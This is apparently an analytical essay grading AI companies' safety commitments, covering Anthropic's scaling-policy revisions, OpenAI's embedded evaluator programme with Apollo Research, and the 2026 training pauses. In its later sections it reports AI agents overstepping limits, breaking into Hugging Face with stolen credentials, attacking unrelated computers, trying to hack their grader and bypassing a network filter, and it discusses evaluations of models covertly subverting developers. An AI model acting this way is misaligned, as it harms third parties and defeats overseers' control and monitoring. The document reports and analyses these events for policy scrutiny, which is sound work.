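Anthropic now has to do very little beyond carrying on with the plans in the table, though it said it was "evaluating the implications". Its promise to delay if it is far ahead probably doesn't apply, since Amodei, according to Mathur, says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic voluntarily postponed training its next model that same month.

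### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the 2023 version, it could not release a model that still rated above "medium" risk after safeguards. The new version has only two levels, "high" and "critical". A high-risk model must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it is released, and a critical-risk model must also have them during development. These rules aren't obviously weaker than the old ones, but the framework covers less because OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as one of its main risk categories.

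The clearer loosening was a new clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI announced the clause openly. Three months later, it treated a product, ChatGPT agent, as high-risk in biology for the first time, which is when the rules for that level began to matter.

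OpenAI's clause is still stricter than Anthropic's version 3.0 in one respect, because OpenAI's requirements apply until it publicly sets them aside, while Anthropic's strongest safeguards don't apply until it finds evidence about its rivals. But OpenAI's conditions give it a motive to argue that any extra risk is small, and OpenAI itself judges that risk.

Google DeepMind had promised less from the start. Its May 2024 framework let it choose between pausing work and taking other measures. In February 2025 it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. Anthropic drew a similar distinction a year later and received much more criticism, probably because people had generally not seen Google's framework as a promise to pause. Google's February 2025 version also added measures against AI systems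 that deceive their developers, and in September 2025 Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

### Repair or breach

Karnofsky argued that the rewrite fixed problems with the policy. He thinks a policy should reduce risk as much as it can for each unit of "business pain", because rules that burden a company heavily and protect little discredit the whole idea. In his account, the ASL-3 standard worked where its targets were difficult but achievable. Blocking jailbreaks required cooperation from teams across the company that had other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without something like the policy. He thought the later levels lacked achievable targets and were distorting the company's plans and its assessment of risk, and he wished the change had come sooner.

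He also doubted that a unilateral pause would help. He expected that, in the political climate at the time, it would make Anthropic look deluded and make it easier for competitors to raise money and hire. He didn't rule out one in future, but he had little confidence that anyone could write down the right conditions in advance.

This is a good argument against having made the promise, and Karnofsky partly accepts that. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he noted that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had always included a warning that it might do so if others didn't make similar commitments. But he accepted that people had easily come away with the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He also wrote that he didn't believe any leading AI company would slow down much on its own because of such a policy,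 which is nearly what the pessimists had been saying since 2023.

One reader objected to how Karnofsky divided the industry into cautious and incautious developers, arguing that a company stops being cautious when it gives up its precautions to keep pace with a reckless one. Karnofsky could reply that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. The objection would be stronger if Anthropic reported that its own models carry high risks and went ahead anyway, which the policy now allows.

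Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option to a promise the company wouldn't follow. They welcomed the coverage of internal models in the Risk Reports and pointed out that Anthropic hadn't lowered any safeguard already in place. But they thought the company could have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and that it would still mostly be "grading its own homework". They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open.

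Events have partly tested one of their predictions. They wrote that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously and could have spurred others to act, while a report that admitted high risk and justified going ahead would not get the same reaction. The test is partial because Anthropic hasn't reported high risk. But when it met its most serious threshold, the news came in a securities filing, and two days later Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

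The same event supports a different argument of Karnofsky's, that a company would be more honest about its thresholds if less depended on them. Anthropic declared, based only on forecasts, that it had met this one. It also let METR examine internal data beforehand. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised a fuller account of how the company measured up to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged, however, that heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check.

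Habryka bases his case that Anthropic broke its word more on what he says employees told him than on the policy's text. He says staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold Anthropic to it. He remembers them saying that the company would revise the policy as it learned more, but he doesn't remember anyone saying that it applied only if other companies adopted something similar. Karnofsky replied that such complaints probably had some truth to them, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what. Habryka hasn't published the conversations, so there is only his word for them, but his account is consistent with the policy's text and with Karnofsky's admission about the impression Anthropic gave.

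Habryka had these conversations because of an older dispute, which Mowshowitz also raised in his criticism of Anthropic. Habryka and others believed that the company had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Habryka also thought it had broken that promise, and many employees disagreed. Another critic wrote in 2026 that Amodei had told early investors that Anthropic would not advance the frontier. In March 2023 Anthropic made a narrower public commitment, saying that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress. A year later it released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals on most of the common tests.

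Nobody has produced a public text in which Anthropic promises to hold back from the frontier, so the promise can't be graded. Whatever Anthropic said privately, it does not hold back now. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that a company can do more to move others towards good practice when it leads, but admitted that being ahead also accelerates the field. According to ETV Bharat, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

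The old dispute makes the new one worse for Anthropic. According to Habryka, employees answered his complaint by contrasting any vague promise about the frontier with the Responsible Scaling Policy, which they called an explicit commitment. If his account is right, they were asking critics to rely on the written policy instead of an unwritten promise, and the company later dropped the main part of that policy too.

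In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) relayed complaints from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin objected to Version 3.0 of the policy, among other things, and to a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he called weaker than the policy and said has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Amodei responded by listing costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model, and Mowshowitz accepted that they had cost the company a lot.

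Calvin's complaint concerns the compliance framework, which Anthropic uses to meet its obligations under laws such as SB 53. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would address legal requirements in separate documents where they differed from the policy. A departure from the policy would therefore not necessarily break the law.

"Weakened" is the right grade for the pause commitment. Anthropic changed the text openly and before the condition for pausing arose, so it never violated a requirement to pause. But the change was more than a repair, because it compromised the commitment's purpose, which was to keep Anthropic from building models whose risks it couldn't contain. Version 3.0 gives that up unless competitors cooperate or fall far behind. If employees gave the assurances that Habryka remembers, the company broke them in February 2026, even if the rewrite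 was sensible.

Whether Anthropic became less safe depends on what it would otherwise have done in November. If it would have paused, the rewrite made it much less cautious. If it would have used the escape clause, the difference is smaller, although that clause required it to make a case to the US government for regulation. If it would have avoided declaring that it had reached the threshold, the public is better informed under version 3.0. Williams and Freund thought a pause unlikely even under the old policy, and Karnofsky's remarks suggest the same.

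| Change | What the company now owes | Effect on safety so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: looser rules for testing, and a wider escape clause | Less | Probably small |
| Anthropic, October 2024: threshold for AI research, and new internal reports | More | Probably good |
| Anthropic, March 2025: no duty to define ASL-4 tests first | Less | Unclear |
| Anthropic, May 2025: sophisticated insiders left out of ASL-3 security | Less | Possibly bad |
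| Anthropic, February 2026: no general pause commitment, and state-level security only recommended | Much less | Little before November 2026, possibly bad since |
| Anthropic, February 2026: Risk Reports and Roadmap | More | Probably good |
| Anthropic, April 2026: Trust can request outside review | More | Too early to tell |
| OpenAI, April 2025: exception for careless competitors | Less | None known |
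| Google DeepMind, February 2025: some safeguards may depend on other companies | Slightly less | None known |

The timing is the strongest evidence for the pessimists. Anthropic dropped the duty to define ASL-4 tests less than two months before it activated ASL-3. It narrowed the security standard about a week before using it, and it removed the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out having crossed it. An innocent explanation is that people examine a rule closely only when it is about to apply to them. But close examination should sometimes make a rule stricter, and Anthropic loosened the rule in all three cases. Three cases are not many, however, and Anthropic was more cautious in one decision from the same period, when it applied the ASL-3 safeguards without being sure that its policy required them.

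## Promises kept, and promises kept only in part

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, which no law required, count against the pessimists' bluntest claim, that voluntary promises are worthless. But individual examples can be picked to support either side, so this section starts with promises that many companies made in the same words. Researchers have checked two sets of these, company by company.

### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

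Wang and colleagues took the wording of their thirty questions from the White House commitments. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company has security practices for the weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76%. They would have agreed on about half by guessing, so many of the questions must have been hard to answer. The researchers blamed this mainly on vague wording in the commitments and the companies' uneven documentation of what they do.

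On average, the companies satisfied 53% of the questions. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Since both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something, the researchers suspected that the first group did better because its normal business already fitted the commitments more closely.

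A high score may not mean that the promise changed anything. Every company got the point for reporting what its models could do, which a company selling a model would do anyway. OpenAI also got the point for letting outsiders test its models, but that promise mostly described what the company was already doing. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4, which came out four months before the White House commitments. OpenAI has widened the tests since then. For GPT-5, outside teams looked at whether the model would deceive or undermine its overseers, among other things.

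Some of the points took little or no effort to earn. The companies did best on watermarking, with an average of 92%, but half of them made no audio or image models and got all four points automatically. All sixteen got another point for belonging to a safety consortium run by a US government institute. Five of Palantir's 11 points came from these two sources.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% and its results section gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure can be right. Eleven companies scored zero and none earned all three points, so the other five could have earned at most 10 of the 48 points available, or about 21%. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight companies scored zero there. Those zeros are harder to excuse than silence about security, because a reward only works if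 people know about it.

OpenAI had the best overall score, but one of the five points it missed was for empowering its trust and safety teams, the subject its critics cared about most. To earn that point, a company had to publish evidence that it gave such a team adequate resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection did. Trust and safety teams usually deal with abuse of a product, so the missed point doesn't confirm what Leike said about the Superalignment team.

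The method has two more limits. A company could earn a point for a step in the right direction even if something else it did worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. The researchers also couldn't compare what the companies did with what they would have done if nobody had signed. The study is good evidence that the companies didn't ignore their commitments, but it doesn't rule out that they kept only the parts that suited them.

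### Twenty companies and one deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to grade because it had a deadline and anyone can check whether a company published one. The frameworks were due when the next summit opened in Paris in February 2025.

On 19 February The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. Four more companies had signed by then, making twenty. In March, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the published documents, still had no document from seven signatories. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, had published only a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices rather than for frontier AI. That left ten of the twenty with a finished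 framework about a month after the deadline.

By December 2025, xAI had finalised its framework and Nvidia had published one, bringing the total to twelve. None of the other signatories on the list published one in the same nine months. According to METR, the six still without a framework were 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Zhang and colleagues count these six, along with IBM and Samsung, as having failed to honour the commitment. That makes eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones.

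xAI and Nvidia kept the promise only in part, because they published their frameworks late. The six companies that published nothing broke it. IBM and Samsung could argue that they kept it in part, but not convincingly, since neither company's document covers the severe risks the promise was about. The ten on-time frameworks also make the promise look more effective than it was. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the summit or in the same month, so the deadline can have produced at most seven. Publishing a framework was also only part of the promise, and the Midas Project faulted Meta even though it had published one.

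Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made a similar promise in December 2024, when they signed domestic safety commitments and pledged to assess their models before release. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, which found that three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek reportedly tested whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but did not publish the results. If so, it kept its promise, but nobody outside the company can confirm this, so the promise should go ungraded.

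### Two promises Anthropic kept

Publishing a document takes little work, so Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are a better test of whether a company will keep a demanding promise. When Anthropic activated them in May 2025 for the launch of Claude Opus 4, it strengthened the security of the model's weights and made the model harder to jailbreak.

The Manifold market on ASL-3 models resolved Yes that month because of Anthropic's own decision, so it adds no independent evidence. But the grade for the promise depends on that decision. Anthropic could have used its uncertainty about the threshold to declare the model safe, but it accepted the work and inconvenience instead.

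Anthropic kept a slightly smaller promise than it had made, since it had narrowed the security standard about a week earlier. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak Claude, and people who succeed tend to report it, so "kept" is a fair grade for the protections against misuse. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell how hard it would be to steal the weights, so giving the security half the same grade means trusting the company.

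Anthropic didn't have to hold back a model to meet ASL-3. It launched Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards already running, which fits Greenblatt's expectation that companies will take precautions as long as they don't fall behind. The institutional pessimists who said that companies would do nothing were wrong here, but not those who said that companies would take only the precautions that didn't put them at a disadvantage.

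Anthropic kept a smaller promise in October 2026, when it met a red-teaming goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap almost three months early. Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weak points. A dated goal is much easier to hold a company to than a threshold nobody can measure. But Anthropic chose both the goal and the date, so it deserves only modest credit for finishing early.

### What OpenAI promised its evaluators

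The hardest promise to grade at the end of 2026 is the one about embedded evaluators. On 12 September, the day Amodei proposed the idea, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Later that month Apollo Research, a British group that tests whether AI systems scheme against their developers, argued for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers had usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo considered this too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the company is using the model internally. A misaligned model might try to corrupt its successor, for example. Safety also depends heavily on whether the company's monitoring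 covers every place the model runs, which testing the model alone cannot reveal. Apollo concluded that meaningful testing needs access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo sells such tests, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal evaluation, is a good example of the risk it described.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four organisations.

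| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed claims, models and time periods; staff chosen by OpenAI |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later the monitoring of its models | One training run at first; narrower than METR's own proposal |
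| Transluce | Gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in training | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.)

Apollo's terms are the best documented. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, they will see relevant code and data, and training records that include the models'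 reasoning and rewards. They can also question versions of a model from partway through training. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to its intellectual property, but not because it is unflattering.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a summary by Apollo of the rules on what Apollo can publish. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week because it slowed down training. Apollo can publish this only if it finds the gap in the records itself or OpenAI formally confirms the story. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can't report what she said, but can say that OpenAI refused and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, and Apollo can tell readers how much the removal matters.

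The deal is useful because a company that knows its assessor will publicly count its refusals has a reason to refuse less often. It is weaker at the earlier stage, when an engineer decides whether to talk. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The rule protects trade secrets, but an employee with bad news has to give it in front of her employer, which few people would volunteer to do after the October dismissals.

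Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Without that access, assessors miss the conversations through which employees mostly learn about problems, and if they have to request each document, they must already suspect what is in it.

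Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but this criticism rests on the published terms. So does its point about METR, which had written in October that outside experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was narrower than METR's proposal. Transluce said that its own access was not comparable to an employee's.

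OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to help develop some and to deepen the relationships. It said the assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, described the access as "deep" and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools its researchers use.

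Both descriptions can be accurate, because the programme goes far beyond what outsiders had before but still falls well short of what Altman promised. Six people working for four months is about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the three investigators who visited for six days after the Hugging Face break-in. Those investigators had so much material to get through that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one investigator said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. In early 2026, several companies had also given METR their most capable internal models, with the models' raw reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That was useful, but METR didn't have people working inside the companies for months.

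OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, which asks only for independent assessments of safety controls. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets that standard, but he noticed that the announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. He called this a likely retreat, though he also said that people should be glad the programme exists and that the four organisations are good choices. He was least sure about Goodfire, whose work looked to him like a contract to help OpenAI. Goodfire had reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence.

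### Apollo's complaint

The arrangement led to a public dispute in less than three weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, who wrote in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment to be "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. Chen said the assessors had OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (Infobae, 2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, notes that neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

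The two men largely agree on the facts, since one very large training run is still one part of one model's training, but they disagree about whether it is enough. OpenAI's own announcement supports Meinke. The company said METR's first phase would cover a single run. For Apollo, it listed selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results and flagged behaviour, and said the evidence would come from internal use as well as training. A record of one run can help show whether that run rewarded subversion, but it can't show that models have never attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them, which is one of the four claims Apollo is supposed to judge.

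In OpenAI's defence, Apollo agreed to terms that limited its access to specified models and periods, and Chen's word "initial" suggests that more could follow. OpenAI had also planned Apollo's work in two stages. Nightingale's researchers wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Nightingale is Von Arx's group, so its memo and her comments to NPR come from a single critic.

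Altman's pledge gets the grade "kept in part". The assessors are credible, no law forced OpenAI to admit them, and it gave them things that outsiders had rarely seen. But unlike employees, they need permission to speak to some staff, and they need OpenAI to confirm what staff tell them before they can rely on it. The pledge had no deadline, so OpenAI can still improve the grade. If it treats the November terms as final, the grade should change to "weakened".

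Anthropic made the same pledge first, but what it has delivered is harder to compare. The clearest result so far is METR's November review of the company's risk report. According to NPR, the review raised concerns about how close companies are to having AI build its own successors, and led to calls for regulation. An outside check that changes the public argument is valuable, but reviewing a report is not the same as working inside the company. It is unconfirmed whether anyone with employee-like access has started work at Anthropic, so the pledge is untested for now. OpenAI has drawn much more criticism, partly because Apollo published its terms in enough detail for people to criticise.

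### When someone else can enforce the promise

In all these cases the company decides what happens if it falls short. OpenAI also has obligations that someone else can enforce. It began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities, so it needed California and Delaware not to block its October 2025 restructuring. As conditions, both states required that the nonprofit keep control of the company and that its safety committee be able to stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

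On paper, this is stronger than any pause commitment in a safety framework. It has no escape clause about competitors, and OpenAI can't quietly rewrite it because the agreement is with a government. Its weakness is that the committee's members are OpenAI directors. An attorney general can insist that the committee exist and have its powers, but can't easily make it use them.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI will contest these allegations. Apollo, one of the assessors, has to accept it if OpenAI withholds a document to protect its intellectual property, but in a lawsuit a court can order the company to produce the document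 under a confidentiality order.

ITPro thought political pressure had forced OpenAI to open up. The Hugging Face scandal and the White House Accord probably did, but the lawsuit is less likely to have done so, because it came so close to the announcement that the four agreements must already have been well advanced.

The new state laws are a weaker form of enforcement. Zhang and colleagues put the maximum civil penalty under California's SB 53 at $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. A fine of that size is unlikely to change a leading AI company's plans. The reporting rules may matter more because they set deadlines. California gives a company 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York gives it 72 hours to report a safety incident. A regulator can prove that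 a company missed a deadline much more easily than that it crossed a capability threshold.

### What the kept promises have in common

| Promise | Grade | Date | Who could check | Main cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: outside testing before release | Kept | Each major release | The testers | Staff time |
| Seoul signatories: publish a framework | Kept by ten of twenty, late by two | February 2025 | Anyone | Staff time |
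| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards | Kept, after a narrowing | When a model might need them | Anyone for jailbreaks, nobody for theft | Work by teams with other priorities |
| Anthropic: red-teaming goal | Kept early | Set by Anthropic | Anthropic | Staff time |
| OpenAI: employee-like access | Kept in part | None | The assessors | Secrecy, and control over bad news |
| OpenAI: 20% of compute | Weakened | July 2027 | Nobody outside | Chips its products could use |
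| Anthropic: general pause commitment | Weakened | None | Nobody, before a pause | Its place in the race |

The clearest difference in the table between the kept promises and the others is what they required companies to give up. Companies kept the promises that took staff time, and loosened or only partly kept those that would have meant giving up chips, secrets or their competitive position. A clear date also helped, but the compute pledge had one and the team was still disbanded.

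The Seoul promise is the most informative case because all the companies signed the same text. It was clear and easy to keep, it had a deadline, and two outside groups published lists of who had complied. Eight of the twenty companies still broke it or came close. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading American companies' industry body, published a framework. The companies that didn't were mostly smaller or based outside the United States, and they get less attention from the journalists and researchers who write about safety. They may also have thought their models were too weak to need a framework, in which case they shouldn't have signed. Making a promise easy to check seems to help mainly when the company cares about criticism from the people checking.

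Some of the clear promises may have held because they were easy to keep, not because they were clear. A company that expects to keep a promise can make it precise, while one that has doubts will prefer phrases like "deep access". The best evidence against this explanation is the ASL-3 promise, which Anthropic wrote in 2023, well before it knew what the safeguards would involve. Even then, the company adjusted the wording once it found out.

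Apollo's pilot should show more clearly whether checking itself makes a difference, because the assessors can publish what OpenAI kept from them. If Apollo reaches firm conclusions on all four claims, Nightingale's forecast will have been wrong and the access will have been better than its critics thought. If Apollo reports that it couldn't judge whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, Altman's pledge will have failed where Apollo said employee-level access mattered most. If OpenAI widens the access before the four months are up, after a public complaint and without a court order, that would be the best evidence yet that an outside checker can get more from a voluntary promise than the company first meant to give.

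## Whether a company would slow down at its own cost

The promises that companies loosened were mostly those that threatened their competitive position. The most pessimistic forecast is that no leading company would ever hold itself back once doing so hurt it, and before 2026 there was little evidence to test this. Anthropic's delay of its first Claude model in 2022 probably cost it billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, but the company was then a start-up of about 50 people. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, both by then preparing to go public, paused work or delayed or withheld releases around ten times between them.

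Few pessimists had flatly predicted, with a date attached, that no company would slow down at its own cost. In January 2025, Greenblatt predicted that a company without a huge lead would delay only briefly for safety. A costly pause of a few weeks would refute the flat prediction but fit Greenblatt's, so the length and cost of the pauses matter more than the fact that they happened.

### The pauses from February to September

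The longest of them concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said in April was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to offer to the public. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), citing Reuters, quotes Amodei as claiming that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". An unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

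Early in June neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was promising to stop on its own. Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, had to determine the rules. By August OpenAI had paused some of its work because of what its agents had done in July.

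An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. Between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents also attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*.

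On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers.

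Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, it disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards for the tests. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company then paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. In its own post of 31 August, Anthropic described a narrower pause, in which it had halted cyber evaluations by outsiders and paused the training environments it considered riskier. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), product teams also stopped developing new features, and teams that had moved to security work had to meet set criteria before returning. Axios added, of both companies, "But neither is stopping."

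OpenAI's widest pause followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and questioned a chatbot outside the company. By the 25th, OpenAI had said it would stop all other training and testing of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India reported that the filter incident triggered the pause, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier cases in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. News broke on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, and KTVU reported that OpenAI researchers had raised concerns.

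The end date of the September pause is unconfirmed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model on 3 December, so OpenAI was releasing new flagship models again within about ten weeks. That probably means it had resumed training, but it could have done most of the work on that model before the pause.

### What Anthropic announced in November

Amodei's essay of 30 November described several measures, which some news reports conflated. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model for six weeks. The passages of the essay that Johnson and others quote differ from this account.

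- Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, will start at least six weeks late for Anthropic's next model, in January instead of November. The six weeks apply only to this.
- Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, and pushed back some launches, until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. This has no end date.
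- It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while testing continued.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. Work on safety is exempt.

Anthropic postponed a training run rather than stopping one already in progress. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research is continuing, and Amodei expects it to recover part of the lost time but by no means all. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers can still use every model Anthropic already sells.

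The release pause is the hardest of the four to pin down, because Amodei says only that it began "recently". Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public on 9 November, along with Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations, so the pause must have begun later or covered other models. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing". That matches Amodei's September essay, in which he said he was not calling for a halt to training, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay was published.

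### Six weeks against a lead of a few months

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The table therefore compares the year's main pauses with a lead of three months, or 91 days, which is one reasonable reading of "a few".

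| What the company held back | Length | Share of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos | About four months | About 130% |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments | Several weeks | 31%, if four weeks |
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | 15% |
| OpenAI: its largest planned run | At least ten days | At least 11% |
| OpenAI: most work on its most capable models | Unconfirmed | Unknown |
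| Anthropic: start of pretraining | At least six weeks | At least 46% |
| Anthropic: new models in capability research | 14 days for each model | At most 15% for each model |

Amodei put the lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most. If Anthropic has a lead of that size, the six-week November delay could use up 12% to 23% of it.

The shares are upper limits. A company that withholds a finished model loses sales, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one, so its position in research may hardly change. The 14-day rule slows Anthropic less than it appears to, because researchers can keep working with the previous model and the two weeks may overlap with testing that Anthropic would have done anyway.

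The faster a company is progressing, the more progress it loses in a delay of any given length. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year, so a six-week delay now loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have before the speedup. METR's range for the speedup was 1.3 to 3 times, which puts the equivalent delay between 8 and 18 weeks.

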